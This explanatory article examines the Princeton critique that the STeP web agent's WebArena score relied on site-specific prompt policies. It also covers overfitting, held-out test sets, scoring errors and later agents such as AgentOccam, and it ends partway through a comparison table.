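# The STeP agent's WebArena score and its site-specific policies

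## What did "AI Agents That Matter" say about STeP and WebArena?

STeP is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on websites. In mid-2024 it held first place on the leaderboard of WebArena, a benchmark for such programs. That July, five Princeton researchers argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) that STeP owed its score to instructions written for the benchmark's tasks, and that the score would mislead anyone choosing a web agent for real work. They blamed the benchmark's design, because WebArena had no hidden tasks that could reveal this kind of tailoring.

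### Web agents and the WebArena benchmark

A language model on its own only produces text, so a developer turns it into a web agent by putting it inside a program that controls a browser. At each step, the program gives the model the user's request, a text version of the current page and some record of the actions so far. The model replies with one action, such as clicking an element, typing in a box, scrolling, switching tabs or going to a web address. The program carries out the action and repeats the cycle until the model outputs a stop command, often with an answer.

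Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built the WebArena benchmark at Carnegie Mellon University. It has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, which each research group hosts on its own machines. It includes six sites (GitLab, Reddit, Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap, an online shop and a content management system for running a shop) and two tools, a calculator and a scratchpad. The team used copies because live websites block bots and change their content without warning. Researchers can reset a copy to the same starting state before every evaluation, so two agents tested a year apart face identical pages.

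WebArena's tasks come from 241 intents, which are templates with blanks for names, dates or products. One intent is "create a {site} account identical to my {other site} one". Each intent produces 3.3 tasks on average.

A typical task is to post the question "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent has to find a suitable forum on the Reddit copy, open the submission form, write the post and submit it. A program then fetches the latest post and checks whether its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". The route the agent took doesn't matter. If the task is to find information, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer word for word, looks for key phrases, or has GPT-4 judge whether the two mean the same. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding the phone number of a shop that doesn't list one, and the correct response to these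 is "N/A".

The success rate is the share of tasks that the checker marks as completed. The best GPT-4 agent in the 2023 paper reached 14.41%. Five computer science graduate students reached 78.24% on one task from each of 170 templates.

That GPT-4 agent worked from a general prompt, with a description of the browser, the allowed actions, a list of rules and two worked examples. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version with an extra instruction to stop if the task looked impossible. With it, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70% overall. That one instruction changed the score by almost three points, though it contained no knowledge of any particular website. This is relevant to STeP because its developers wrote a good deal more than one instruction.

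### How STeP works

STeP stands for Stacked LLM Policies for Web Actions. Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues (2023) developed the agent at ASAPP Research and Cornell University and described it in *SteP* (their capitalization). They started from the problem that a prompt covering every kind of web task gets very long, and instructions meant for one kind of task start to affect the model's behavior on another.

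STeP splits the prompt into policies. Each policy is a smaller prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask, such as searching through a list or filling in a form. The model can call a policy much as a program calls a subroutine, and any policy can call any other or a new copy of itself.

With calls nested inside calls, the program has to keep track of who called whom. STeP does this with a stack, a list on which items go on and come off only at the top. In the paper's notation the stack is $\langle \pi_0 | \pi_1 | \dots | \pi_i \rangle$, where $\pi_0$ is the policy that started the task and $\pi_i$, at the top, is the one now in control. Each policy keeps its own history of what it has seen and done. At every step the policy in control does one of the following:

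1. It acts on the page, for example with a click. The stack stays as it was, and the action and the resulting page go into that policy's history.
2. It calls another policy. The new policy goes on top of the stack with an empty history and takes control. Nothing happens on the web page.
3. It ends, optionally with a result. It comes off the stack, the result goes into the history of the policy below, and that policy resumes. Again nothing happens on the web page.

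Sodhi and colleagues illustrate this with a request to find all commits by a certain user across all repositories. (A repository stores a project's code, and a commit is one recorded change to it.) STeP starts with a policy called search_list, which goes through the repositories. Each repository contains another list to search, its commits, so the policy calls a second search_list with different arguments. The second copy pages through the commits, returns the user's, and comes off the stack. The first copy now has the result in its history, without the pages the second one went through, and moves on to the next repository. When there are no repositories left, it returns the full list and the task is done.

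The depth of the stack depends on the task, so nobody has to fix a hierarchy in advance. Adding a skill requires no code changes, only a prompt and a short description in the library.

Nothing in this mechanism is specific to WebArena. A developer could use the same stack with policies for an airline's booking system, and Sodhi and colleagues tested it on a simulator of one. Any knowledge of particular websites has to come from the text of the policies. The team wrote 14 policies for WebArena after grouping intents that call for similar work, and the Princeton paper "AI Agents That Matter" criticizes those policies.

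### The charge

"AI Agents That Matter" gave STeP's leaderboard score as 35.8%, more than double that of the best baseline agent in the WebArena paper and over 10 percentage points above the next-best agent. (The latest version of the STeP paper gives 33.5%.) It explained this lead by saying that "STeP hardcodes policies to solve the specific tasks included in WebArena." Hardcoding something means writing it into a program beforehand rather than leaving the program to work it out.

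"AI Agents That Matter" takes its example from WebArena's copy of Reddit, where several tasks involve opening a user's profile. An agent without special instructions would have to find a link to the profile and click it. STeP's policy instead tells the model to add "/user/user_name" to the site's base address. This is quick and reliable, but it stops working if the site's owners change the address format.

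Researchers call changes of this sort, in a site's layout or address structure, drift. Real websites drift all the time, but WebArena's copies stay identical for every agent to make the benchmark reproducible, so it can't test whether an agent copes with change. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that drift is hard to build into a benchmark. Benchmark developers would have to collect real changes from published websites, add them to the test and keep them secret, or else agent developers would tailor their systems to those changes too.

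"AI Agents That Matter" also argued that small risks add up, because an agent may call policies dozens of times in one task. If each call fails independently with probability $p$, a task with $n$ calls succeeds with probability $(1-p)^n$. A blog post by the same authors, *New paper*, uses a flight-booking agent with a 2% failure rate per call. At that rate, a task with 50 calls succeeds with probability $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%.

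The arithmetic is correct, but it fits drift poorly because the failures aren't independent. Calls that rely on the same address format break together when that format changes. A capable model might also notice that it has landed on an error page and look for a link to click. The example shows that one of STeP's instructions depends on a detail of one website, but not how much of the 35.8% depends on such details.

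Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that STeP's developers had goals "orthogonal to the benchmark developers' goals". STeP's developers wanted policies that combine well for a fixed set of tasks known in advance, and their design choices make sense for that purpose. A company that wants to automate the same twenty jobs on its own internal website might want exactly this. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the score would mislead downstream developers, who build products on top of existing agents and might consult the leaderboard to learn how well web agents do on real websites. STeP coauthors Paloma Sodhi and Yoav Artzi gave feedback on a draft of the Princeton paper.

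### Overfitting and held-out sets

This problem is generally called overfitting. A developer fits a system so closely to particular test items that its score overstates how well it would do on new ones. In the extreme case, a lookup table that stored the right sequence of clicks for each of WebArena's 812 tasks could score 100% and be unable to do anything else. Milder forms of overfitting are much harder to spot.

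Kapoor and colleagues thought agents were more prone to overfitting to benchmarks than plain language models. The usual worry with a language model is contamination, where test questions end up in the training data and the model may learn the answers. With an agent, the developer can write knowledge of the test directly into the program. Agent benchmarks also tend to be small, typically a few hundred tasks, so a developer can feasibly go through them and write instructions for each kind of task.

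The standard defense in machine learning against tailoring a system to a test is a held-out set of test material that developers can't see while they build the system. Tailoring an agent to the visible tasks then improves its score only if it also helps on the hidden ones. WebArena has no held-out set, and Kapoor and colleagues found no sign that its developers planned one.

The contents of a hidden test set should depend on WebArena's purpose, which "AI Agents That Matter" could not determine for certain. If WebArena is meant to measure skill at a fixed kind of task, the hidden set should include altered versions of its websites, to test whether agents can handle changes to the sites. If it is meant to measure ability at any task on the web, the hidden set needs new tasks on new sites, such as booking a plane or train ticket. The paper says STeP and similar agents would score far worse on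 that second kind of test, since "none of the hardcoded policies would be effective."

This is a prediction, since Kapoor and colleagues did not report running STeP on unfamiliar websites or on altered copies of the familiar ones. "None" is also a strong word, because a policy for searching a list could contain some advice that works on many sites and some that works on only one.

Kapoor and colleagues still assigned responsibility to benchmark developers, arguing that designing one benchmark without shortcuts is much easier than checking every agent for them. This argument has some merit in WebArena's case. Zhou and colleagues had observed that tasks from the same template usually call for similar reasoning, and had presented WebArena as a place to test methods that reuse successful strategies. They had in mind agents that remember earlier attempts, but a human developer who reads the public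 templates and writes a strategy for each group of tasks is doing something fairly similar, and Kapoor and colleagues cite no WebArena rule against it.

### Faults in the scoring

"AI Agents That Matter" also criticizes how the STeP team ran its evaluation. The team left out eight of the 812 tasks, and Kapoor and colleagues couldn't establish why. WebArena's copy of Reddit also limits how often a user may post, which affected 30 of the 129 Reddit tasks in STeP's run. In one log, the agent had to post a question about where new drivers could practice in Pittsburgh. The site refused the post, the agent stopped with the answer "N/A", and the log recorded a success.

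Kapoor and colleagues didn't publish a corrected score for STeP, but a rough lower bound is possible. If 35.8% is a share of 804 tasks, STeP had about 288 successes. Counting all 30 affected Reddit tasks as false successes and the eight missing tasks as failures still leaves a score of about 32%, well above the next agent on the leaderboard, which scored below 26%. There may have been other false successes that the paper doesn't count, but it would take a lot of them to erase the lead. An unfinished login routine for the Reddit copy also made the original WebArena agent fail silently on some tasks, so "more than double" probably overstates STeP's advantage over that baseline a little.

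The rest of *AI Agents That Matter* covers much more than web agents. It argues that evaluations should control for cost, that model developers and downstream developers need different benchmarks, and that a lack of standards makes published agent results hard to reproduce.

The peer-reviewed version of *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in May 2025. Its passage on STeP, including the 35.8% score and the prediction about new websites, is unchanged from the preprint. It still calls STeP "the top agent" on the leaderboard, a description written in mid-2024. The survey of agent benchmarks in the surrounding argument grew from 17 to 33, and the number with neither a held-out set nor a stated plan for one rose from 7 to 17. An added sentence cites evidence that small interface changes can disrupt web agents, but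 that evidence concerns other agents. The new version does not test STeP on websites that have changed or on unseen tasks.

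## What was written into STeP's policies, and how much did they add to its score?

Sodhi and colleagues printed the instructions for 14 of STeP's policies in an appendix, so anyone can check the claim that the agent hardcodes WebArena's tasks. Some of the instructions would help on almost any website, many describe one particular site, and a few seem to have been written for particular test tasks. STeP scored far higher with these policies than earlier agents did without them, but the published experiments can't separate the effect of the site knowledge from that of splitting one long prompt into several short ones.

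### The 14 prompts

All 14 prompts start with the same template. It lists the browser actions and policies available to GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model STeP used for its WebArena results, and requires the model to give a reason and a single action at each step. Each policy's own instructions come next, followed by worked examples, which the appendix leaves out.

The template also has a one-line description of each policy, and every description names a WebArena site:

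| Site | Policies |
|---|---|
| GitLab | find_commits, search_issues, create_project, create_group |
| Reddit | find_subreddit, find_user |
| Shop | search_order, list_products, search_reviews |
| Shop administration | find_customer_review, find_order, search_customer |
| Maps | find_directions, search_nearest_place |

The general search_list policy, which Sodhi and colleagues used to explain how the stack works, isn't among them.

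Still, plenty of the advice in these policies would be useful to web agents on other sites. In search_order, which handles questions about past purchases, the model has to do sums one step at a time and write a note about each page it visits, so that it doesn't keep opening the same order. In search_reviews it has to scroll to the end of the page before answering, and in find_order it has to clear old filters before setting new ones.

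Other instructions are directions for navigating a particular site. To find a product's reviews in the shop's administration pages, the model should click Reports, choose "By Products", type the product's name into the cell under the Product heading and click "Show Reviews". It should add "?product_list_order=price" to the page's address to sort the shop's products by price, or "?price=0-25" to list only items up to $25. The find_user policy, which Kapoor and colleagues chose as their example, works the same way.

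One such instruction works around a fault in the map site, whose search box can't interpret "CMU", the usual abbreviation for Carnegie Mellon University. To find cafes near "CMU Hunt Library", the model has to search for the university's full name, click the result to center the map, and then search for cafes near Hunt Library. The workaround matters more on WebArena than it would elsewhere, because the benchmark comes from Carnegie Mellon and its tasks often mention the university. One task in Hugging Face's *webarena g rubrics*, for instance, is to find the minimum travel time by car from REI to CMU.

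Some of the site knowledge would carry over to real websites. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) explains that WebArena's developers built the copies with open-source software. Directions for GitLab's menus would therefore probably work on another company's GitLab server if the version was similar. The real Reddit also puts "/user/" before a username in profile addresses, so the Princeton example happens to work there too. But to confirm that it has reached a forum, find_subreddit has the model look for "/f/" and the forum's name in the text version of the page, while the real Reddit uses "/r/".

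A few rules are so narrow that they look like repairs for particular failures:

- When searching for a product's reviews, use only the first word of its name, "like Zoe, or Antonia or Chloe".
- Enter the social security administration in Pittsburgh as "Social Security Administration, Pittsburgh".
- Send any request to "open my latest issue" through search_issues.
- If the user spent nothing on the date in question, answer "$0".
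- If the user asks to change the delivery address on an order, answer "N/A".

The delivery address rule is useful on a benchmark where "N/A" is the correct response to impossible tasks. A general instruction to give up on impossible tasks had made Zhou and colleagues' GPT-4 agent abandon more than half of the feasible ones. STeP's rule avoids this problem because it applies only to a specific request that the shop can't carry out. A real assistant would also need to know that the shop can't do this, so the rule is useful outside the benchmark too.

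"Hardcodes" describes the policies only loosely, because they are instructions in English and GPT-4 Turbo still has to read the page, decide which policy to call and choose every action. The model often fails even with a policy written for the task. For example, the search_issues policy gives detailed directions for checking whether the latest issue with a given keyword is closed, but STeP completed only 20% of those tasks in the run that scored 35.8%. The address suffixes are the closest to strict hardcoding, since the model copies them more or less exactly.

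### How closely the examples match WebArena's tasks

The template includes one example call for each policy to show the model when to use it. Several of these calls follow WebArena's own wording. The example for search_reviews is "List out reviewers, if exist, who mention about ear cups being small". *CoAct* (2024), a paper on a different agent, lists a WebArena template with the same odd grammar, "List out reviewers, if exist, who mention about {{description}}". It also lists templates that match STeP's examples for listing products by price and for adding up spending at One Stop Market, WebArena's shop.

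The example for find_directions is to check whether the social security administration in Pittsburgh is within an hour's drive of Carnegie Mellon. Tasks 37 to 40 in a copy of WebArena's task list on Hugging Face have the same wording with other places, such as a police station and a Walmart.

Five more examples correspond to templates that appear in shortened form in the STeP paper's results, including finding a customer by phone number and creating a GitLab group with certain members. In total, nine of the 14 examples correspond to recognizable WebArena templates.

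These matches confirm that the developers worked from WebArena's templates, as they disclosed when they described grouping similar intents. The matches don't show that anyone gave the model answers. An example call contains only a request and the name of a policy, so it mainly helps the model pick the right policy. GPT-4 Turbo could probably pick the same one if a user phrased the request differently.

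### How much the policies added

Sodhi and colleagues report that the 14 policies cover at least 50 of 170 intents, and that gains were largest on the shop and Reddit, where the policies cover a larger share of the intents. STeP improved on the success rate of an earlier GPT-4 agent, which used a single general prompt, from 11% to 55% on Reddit, from 20% to 51% on the shop, and only from 15% to 27% on the map site. This pattern would be expected if the content of the policies drove the improvement, but there are only five sites to judge from, and the paper doesn't give coverage figures for each one.

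A rough calculation gives a sense of how well the policies would have to work. Let $c$ be the share of tasks that the policies cover, $x$ the success rate on those tasks and $u$ the success rate on the rest. The overall score is then

$$s = cx + (1-c)u.$$

Suppose all intents have the same number of tasks, so that $c = 50/170 \approx 0.294$, and suppose STeP does no better on uncovered tasks than the earlier agent's overall 15%. To reach the later score of 33.5%, it would need

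$$x = \frac{0.335 - 0.706 \times 0.15}{0.294} \approx 0.78.$$

In this illustration, STeP completes about 78% of the tasks it has policies for and 15% of the others. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If uncovered tasks succeed 20% of the time, the figure for covered tasks drops to 66%. The total number of intents is also uncertain, because Zhou and colleagues counted 241 templates. If the policies covered 50 of those 241, the success rate on covered tasks, $x$, would have to exceed 100%, so on that count either the policies cover more than 50 intents or STeP also improved on tasks without a matching policy.

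The published results suggest that 78% is at least plausible. Sodhi and colleagues report separate success rates for 25 intents, most of which closely match what one of the 14 policies does. In the earlier run, STeP averaged 76% on these 25, compared with 13% for the earlier agent. STeP averaged 36% across all intents, so it must have averaged just under 30% on the rest.

High success on covered tasks could still come from how STeP organizes its prompts as well as from what they contain. To study the organization, Sodhi and colleagues built two agents called Flat-4k and Flat-8k. Each put instructions and examples from the policies into one prompt, with a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). The latest version of the paper gives these overall scores:

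| Agent | Prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPT-4 agent | One general prompt | 15% |
| Flat-4k | Policy text in one prompt, up to 4,000 tokens | 20% |
| Flat-8k | Policy text in one prompt, up to 8,000 tokens | 23% |
| STeP | Separate policies, each up to 4,000 tokens | 33% |

Sodhi and colleagues concluded that long prompts make it hard for the model to attend to the relevant instructions. They noted that success on some intents fell when the limit doubled. For example, success at summarizing criticisms of a product fell from 60% to 40%, but with about five tasks per intent, that is a difference of one task.

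The comparison doesn't support crediting site knowledge with the 8 points between the earlier agent and Flat-8k, and the stack with the other 10. Fourteen policies of up to 4,000 tokens each may not fit into 8,000 tokens, so Flat-8k may have had less site knowledge than STeP as well as a different structure. The Flat scores are also the same in both versions of the paper, while STeP's score changed from 36% to 33%, so the latest version seems to compare a new run of STeP with old runs of the Flat agents.

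The missing experiment is a version of STeP with the same stack but generic policies, such as one for searching any list and one for filling in any form. The closer its score was to 33%, the more of the gain over 15% would come from the structure rather than the site knowledge.

Sodhi and colleagues did use generic policies on MiniWoB++, an older benchmark with much simpler web pages, for jobs such as filling in text and choosing dates. STeP completed 96% of the tasks, while a single-prompt agent with examples completed 72%. This suggests that splitting up a prompt can help even without knowledge of a particular website. But STeP's policies had 21 examples between them and the single prompt had seven, so the extra examples may explain part of the gain. The gain may also be a different size on WebArena's more complex pages.

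### Errors in the 35.8% run

These estimates assume that the scores are correct, but Kapoor and colleagues found several problems with the run behind the 35.8%. The least serious is that the run was missing eight tasks. STeP's score would have been about 35.5% if it had failed all eight and about 36.5% if it had completed them all.

The false successes are harder to assess because Kapoor and colleagues don't explain why the checker passed the Pittsburgh driving task after the site had refused the agent's post. An identical post may already have been on the site, from an earlier attempt or an earlier step in the same attempt.

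The posting limit affected only 2 of 129 Reddit tasks in a run of the original WebArena agent, compared with 30 in STeP's. The weaker agent probably reached the point of submitting a post much less often. (Other counts, including the one in *Beyond Browsing*, give 106 Reddit tasks and 48 tasks that span several sites. The Princeton figure of 129 probably includes some of the latter.)

A blocked post could lower STeP's score, if the checker recorded a failure on a task STeP would otherwise have completed, or raise it, if the checker recorded a success anyway. Kapoor and colleagues counted the affected tasks but not how many raised or lowered the score, so their count alone can't show whether 35.8% was too high or too low.

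Sodhi and colleagues later published a run on all 812 tasks on the project's code page, with a score of 33.5%. In their instructions, they explain that the copy of Reddit allows no more than three posts an hour, and they recommend waiting 21 minutes before each new Reddit task, which adds up to about 37 hours for 106 tasks. They also stress that researchers should reset the websites before a run, because leftover changes affect the results.

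The table compares the later run with the site scores in the version of the paper that Sodhi and colleagues posted in April 2024:

| Site | Tasks in later run | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 180 | 30% | 31.7% |
| Reddit | 106 | 55% | 59.4% |
| Shop | 187 | 51% | 36.9% |
| Shop administration | 182 | 28% | 24.2% |
| Maps | 109 | 27% | 30.3% |
| Several sites | 48 | no separate score | 12.5% |
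| All | 812 | 35.8% | 33.5% |

The biggest change was on the shop, although the Princeton paper's specific complaints mostly concern Reddit. If the earlier shop score also refers to 187 tasks, successes there fell from about 95 to 69, a larger drop than in the total, which fell from about 288 to 272. On the same assumption, Reddit successes rose by about five. That fits the idea that the posting limit had lowered STeP's score more than false successes had raised it, but a difference of five tasks could easily be chance.

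These figures aren't enough to identify a single cause for the change. The later run used GPT-4 Turbo's April 9, 2024 version, while the paper's appendix lists a preview version as the default. The later run also used WebArena's code as of May 29, 2024, included the missing tasks and presumably followed the advice about waiting. The model or the benchmark code could have affected the shop results, but Sodhi and colleagues didn't test them separately. The code page doesn't include a reason for the new run.

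The latest version of the paper reports a score of 33.5% but describes the test as having 804 tasks, while Sodhi and colleagues' project page still gives 35.8%.

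## Was STeP overfitted to WebArena?

STeP was probably overfitted to WebArena if the benchmark is meant to show how well an agent would do on websites its developers have never seen. If it is only meant to cover more tasks of the same kinds on the same sites, STeP's score is probably roughly accurate. The Princeton group had good reason to expect a large drop on new websites, but the size of that drop is still a guess.

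### Four levels of generality

Kapoor and colleagues distrust STeP's score because WebArena has no held-out set that could reveal whether an agent was tailored to the benchmark's tasks. They argue that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out tasks should differ from the visible ones. They sort benchmarks into four levels of generality and check whether each of 17 agent benchmarks has a held-out set suited to its level, accepting a stated plan to create one.

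| Level | What the benchmark measures | What developers must not see | Benchmarks that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task under fixed conditions | New items of the same sort | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | One task under changing conditions, including drift | Items that differ from the visible ones | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | New tasks | 1 of 8 |
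| General-purpose | Tasks in several domains, such as browsing and robotics | New domains | 0 of 2 |

A benchmark can have a held-out set and still fail this check. ALFWorld, which tests agents on household tasks, holds out some rooms and task instances, but the held-out tasks belong to the same six types as the visible ones. Kapoor and colleagues wanted it to hold out whole task types. The only domain-general benchmark that passed was Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks that holds out two broad categories of website.

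Kapoor and colleagues counted seven benchmarks, including WebArena, that had neither a held-out set nor a plan for one. The seven also include MINT and τ-bench, whose developers had said they would add new tasks. If adding tasks to a public benchmark counts as planning a held-out set, the number falls to five, which still includes WebArena.

Assigning a benchmark to a level of generality involves some guesswork, because few benchmark papers state how general the benchmark is meant to be. Kapoor and colleagues listed WebArena as domain-general, partly because its developers had criticized earlier web benchmarks for lacking task diversity.

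### How the verdict depends on the level

If WebArena is only meant to measure performance on its own kinds of task, the hidden tasks would be new versions of the existing templates, with a different customer's phone number or a different product. STeP would probably keep most of its score, since most of its policies work for any name or date. A few narrow rules, such as the one for finding the Social Security Administration in Pittsburgh, would be useless.

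If WebArena is task-specific, its hidden test set has to include altered copies of its websites. STeP would fail tasks where an alteration affected an address or menu that its policies mention. The number of failures would depend on which alterations the testers chose, so without data on how real sites change, this reading doesn't give a single answer to whether STeP was overfitted.

The case against STeP is much stronger on the domain-general reading, where the hidden tasks are on new websites. Some of the advice in its policies would be useful anywhere, such as taking notes on pages already visited. But that advice is inside policies whose descriptions each name a WebArena site, and the model gets a policy's instructions only after calling it. On an airline's website, the model would have little reason to call a policy for searching shop orders.

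STeP would then have to rely on its general template and the ordinary browser actions. The earlier GPT-4 agent with one general prompt scored 15% on WebArena, so a score near 15% is a reasonable guess for STeP on new sites of similar difficulty. A fall from 33.5% to 15% would justify the phrase "drastically lower" in Kapoor and colleagues' prediction.

### Why the Princeton group holds benchmark designers responsible

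Kapoor and colleagues note that developers can take shortcuts unintentionally. Someone who reads failed attempts and fixes the prompt after each one will end up with instructions that suit the test, even if every fix looked sensible. This supports their point that fixing one benchmark is easier than checking every agent. They also attribute much of the progress in machine learning to benchmarks that provide a level playing field.

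These are good reasons to start with the benchmark, but agent developers still bear some responsibility. They know best what they put into their prompts and can disclose it with almost no effort. The STeP team did so by publishing its code, its prompts and the model's raw outputs. The Princeton group found the false success on the Pittsburgh driving task in log files that the team had supplied.

### Do small risks add up?

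The Princeton argument that small risks add up assumes dozens of policy calls in one task. With 24 calls that each work 98% of the time and fail independently, the chance that all succeed is

$$0.98^{24} \approx 0.62.$$

STeP's tasks on WebArena were shorter than this example assumes. Sodhi and colleagues recorded an average of 10.0 actions per task. Each policy call normally leads to at least one action, so an average task probably did not involve dozens of calls. With ten calls, the same formula gives about 82%.

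Since one changed address breaks every call to the same policy, the number of different policies in a task matters more than the number of calls. Let $q$ be the chance that drift has broken any one policy, and assume that policies break independently of each other. A task that needs $k$ different policies is then unaffected with probability

$$(1-q)^k,$$

however often it calls each of them. None of WebArena's sites has more than four of the 14 policies. With $q = 0.02$, a task on one site that used all four would still have a 92% chance of being unaffected.

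Drift would probably break one group of tasks at a time, such as everything that starts from a Reddit profile. A company that monitored its agent could notice this and rewrite one line of a prompt. The policies are still brittle in that a single change can disable them, but the effect on an average task is smaller than the compounding argument implies.

### What STeP's developers were trying to do

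The limitations Sodhi and colleagues list support the view that they designed STeP for fixed tasks known in advance. They write that a user has to identify common subtasks and write a prompt for each in any new domain, and that both require domain knowledge. They leave the automatic discovery of policies to future work.

Other parts of the paper are more ambitious. The introduction presents the web as an open-ended space of tasks, and the abstract compares STeP's 33.5% with the 14.9% of an earlier GPT-4 agent without mentioning that STeP's prompts contain directions for the test sites. Someone who read only the abstract could easily attribute the whole difference to better general web ability.

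The stated limitation also affects what would count as a fair test on a new website. The Princeton prediction is about running the WebArena policies unchanged, but anyone using STeP as intended would write new policies for the new site. STeP might then do well, and a company would mainly want to know how many hours of work each site takes, which Sodhi and colleagues don't report.

The STeP team also tested the stack method outside WebArena, with other policies. On MiniWoB++, a benchmark of simple web pages, STeP averaged 96% success over 45 tasks, and the worked examples in its seven policies came from only six of them. Success on the tasks without examples ranged from 54% on one checkbox task to 100% on many others, which shows that policies can transfer to such tasks. However, the team had chosen the policies by looking for subtasks that recur in the benchmark, so the tasks weren't new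 to the people writing the prompts.

A small test on live airline websites addressed overfitting more directly. STeP had to search the JetBlue, American Airlines and United sites for flights described in short simulated conversations. All its examples came from JetBlue. Sodhi and colleagues ran STeP ten times per site and compared its behavior with a human's recorded actions. They report that it generalized to the other airlines, while an agent with a single prompt did not.

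That is some evidence that the method can handle an unfamiliar layout, but it is limited because flight search forms all require much the same information and the test covered one kind of task on two new sites. The test also can't show how the WebArena policies would transfer, since STeP didn't use them in it.

### AgentOccam

Within months of the Princeton paper, other agents had passed STeP on WebArena without human-written policies for its sites. *AGENTOCCAM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept one general prompt and changed the model's input and available actions. The agent gets the whole page at once and cannot scroll or hover, because models tended to waste steps on these actions. A program strips repeated text from each page and keeps only the relevant parts of earlier pages in the history. Two extra actions let the model start a new plan or abandon a failing one.

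Yang and colleagues ran AgentOccam on the 812 tasks and reran STeP, using GPT-4 Turbo for both. AgentOccam scored 43.1% and STeP scored 33.3%. For both agents, they corrected faulty checkers and restarted tasks that had run into Reddit's posting limit. STeP's score was still within 0.2 points of the 33.5% its developers had reported, so scoring errors probably explain very little of its result.

Yang and colleagues then added STeP's strategies to AgentOccam:

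| Site | AgentOccam | AgentOccam with STeP's strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| Shop administration | 45.6% | 36.3% |
| GitLab | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Maps | 46.8% | 47.7% |
| Reddit | 61.3% | 50.9% |
| Several sites | 14.6% | 18.8% |
| All | 43.1% | 41.1% |

They concluded that task-specific strategies help on tasks they fit but distract the model on others. In one Reddit task, STeP's instructions for finding forums direct the model to an alphabetical list, so the combined agent kept leaving the forum it needed and going back to the list. If STeP's advice can mislead a model on the site it was written for, it could plausibly do so on other sites too.

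The overall drop of two points is harder to interpret, because the two agents also could take different actions. According to Yang and colleagues' action counts, the combined agent hovered and went directly to web addresses, which AgentOccam can't do, and didn't use AgentOccam's planning actions. An earlier version of AgentOccam without those planning actions scored 38.2%, less than the combined agent. STeP's strategies may therefore have helped overall while the loss of the planning actions hurt.

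One of STeP's gains on the shop clearly comes from fitting the agent to the test. Some tasks ask for a draft email to the shop's owner, written in the contact form. WebArena's checker looks for the text in the unsent form, so an agent that presses the submit button fails. Yang and colleagues found that capable agents always sent the message unless their prompt told them not to, as STeP's prompt did. Leaving the draft unsent is a good reading of the request, but a developer probably wouldn't have written the rule without seeing how the checker works or which attempts failed.

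The STeP paper doesn't print this rule and refers readers to the code for its less common prompts, so the 14 prompts it does print may understate how much STeP was tailored to WebArena. The rule can't have added much to the score, since a WebArena template produces only 3.3 tasks on average.

Yang and colleagues avoided writing site-specific rules for AgentOccam, but the 190 tasks they call their development set came from the same 812 WebArena tasks used to test it. They can't rule out that their general design choices happen to suit WebArena. They also tested AgentOccam on 129 tasks from WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses real websites. It completed 54.3% of them, compared with 51.9% for Agent-E, another web agent, a difference of about three tasks. They didn't run STeP on these tasks.

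### Agent Workflow Memory

In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) had an agent write its own equivalent of STeP's policies. The agent starts with only the basic browser actions. After each task, a language model judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, a model extracts a reusable routine, called a workflow, and replaces details such as product names with blanks. The agent sees the saved workflows when it attempts later tasks. On the map site, for instance, it learned to find a place by name and later built on that to find a place's zip code.

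Wang and colleagues' agent scored 35.5% on WebArena, compared with 33.0% for STeP. They took STeP's score from its paper and used an older version of GPT-4 for their agent, so this comparison is less controlled than Yang and colleagues' rerun. STeP still scored higher on the shopping site (37.0% to 30.8%) and on Reddit (59.0% to 50.9%), where its policies cover the largest share of the templates.

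The learned workflows also contain site knowledge. One published GitLab example has the agent click element 311 to open the list of contributors, which looks at least as fragile as STeP's address for user profiles. But Wang and colleagues' agent can learn workflows on a new site without a person writing them. On a hidden test set, STeP would be at a disadvantage because its developers wrote its site knowledge beforehand, while their agent could learn during the test.

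On WebArena, a workflow learned from one task during the test could give away most of another task from the same template. To check for this, Wang and colleagues ran a test with only one task from each template. Their agent scored 33.2% and STeP scored 32.1%. STeP's result suggests that its overall score doesn't depend on a few templates with many tasks. It doesn't measure how STeP performs on unseen templates, because its developers had access to all the templates when they wrote the policies.

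Wang and colleagues also used Mind2Web to test their agent on unfamiliar websites. On categories of website absent from the training data, it chose the right next step 35.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for an earlier agent called MindAct. The two agents completed only 1.7% and 1.0% of whole tasks, respectively. STeP wasn't part of this comparison.

### Why beating STeP doesn't measure its overfitting

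AgentOccam's 9.8-point lead over STeP on WebArena doesn't measure how much WebArena overstates STeP's performance on new tasks of the kind a user cares about. Measuring that requires STeP's score on those new tasks, and the lead depends only on the two agents' WebArena scores. AgentOccam would be 9.8 points ahead on WebArena whether STeP scored 30% or 10% on new websites.

The later results show that an agent can reach STeP's score without a person writing policies for the test sites. This weakens a possible defense of STeP, that doing well on WebArena required such policies. The results also give a company choosing an agent for unfamiliar websites a reason to prefer AgentOccam, which scored higher and had at least some results on real sites.

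Measuring $s'$ would have been fairly easy by late 2024, because Yang and colleagues had a working copy of STeP and 129 tasks on real websites that they could have run it on. They don't report running the WebArena policies on a site outside the benchmark, and neither do Wang and colleagues, the Princeton group, or STeP's developers.

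## Would newer web-agent tests expose an agent like STeP?

Tests on unfamiliar websites would expose an agent like STeP, because its site-specific rules would rarely apply there. Most other newer tests probably wouldn't. They keep WebArena's sites and change the scoring, the tasks or the reliability of the connection, so an agent with rules for those sites keeps its advantage.

The table compares the tests by how two of STeP's rules would probably fare on them. One rule is for building the address of a Reddit user's profile, and the other is for answering "N/A" to a request to change an order's delivery address.

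| Kind of test | Profile address rule | "N/A" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same tasks and sites, corrected scoring | Works | Works after a small change of wording |
| New tasks on the same sites | Works | Works if a task asks for this change |
| Temporary faults on the same sites | Works after a reload | Works |
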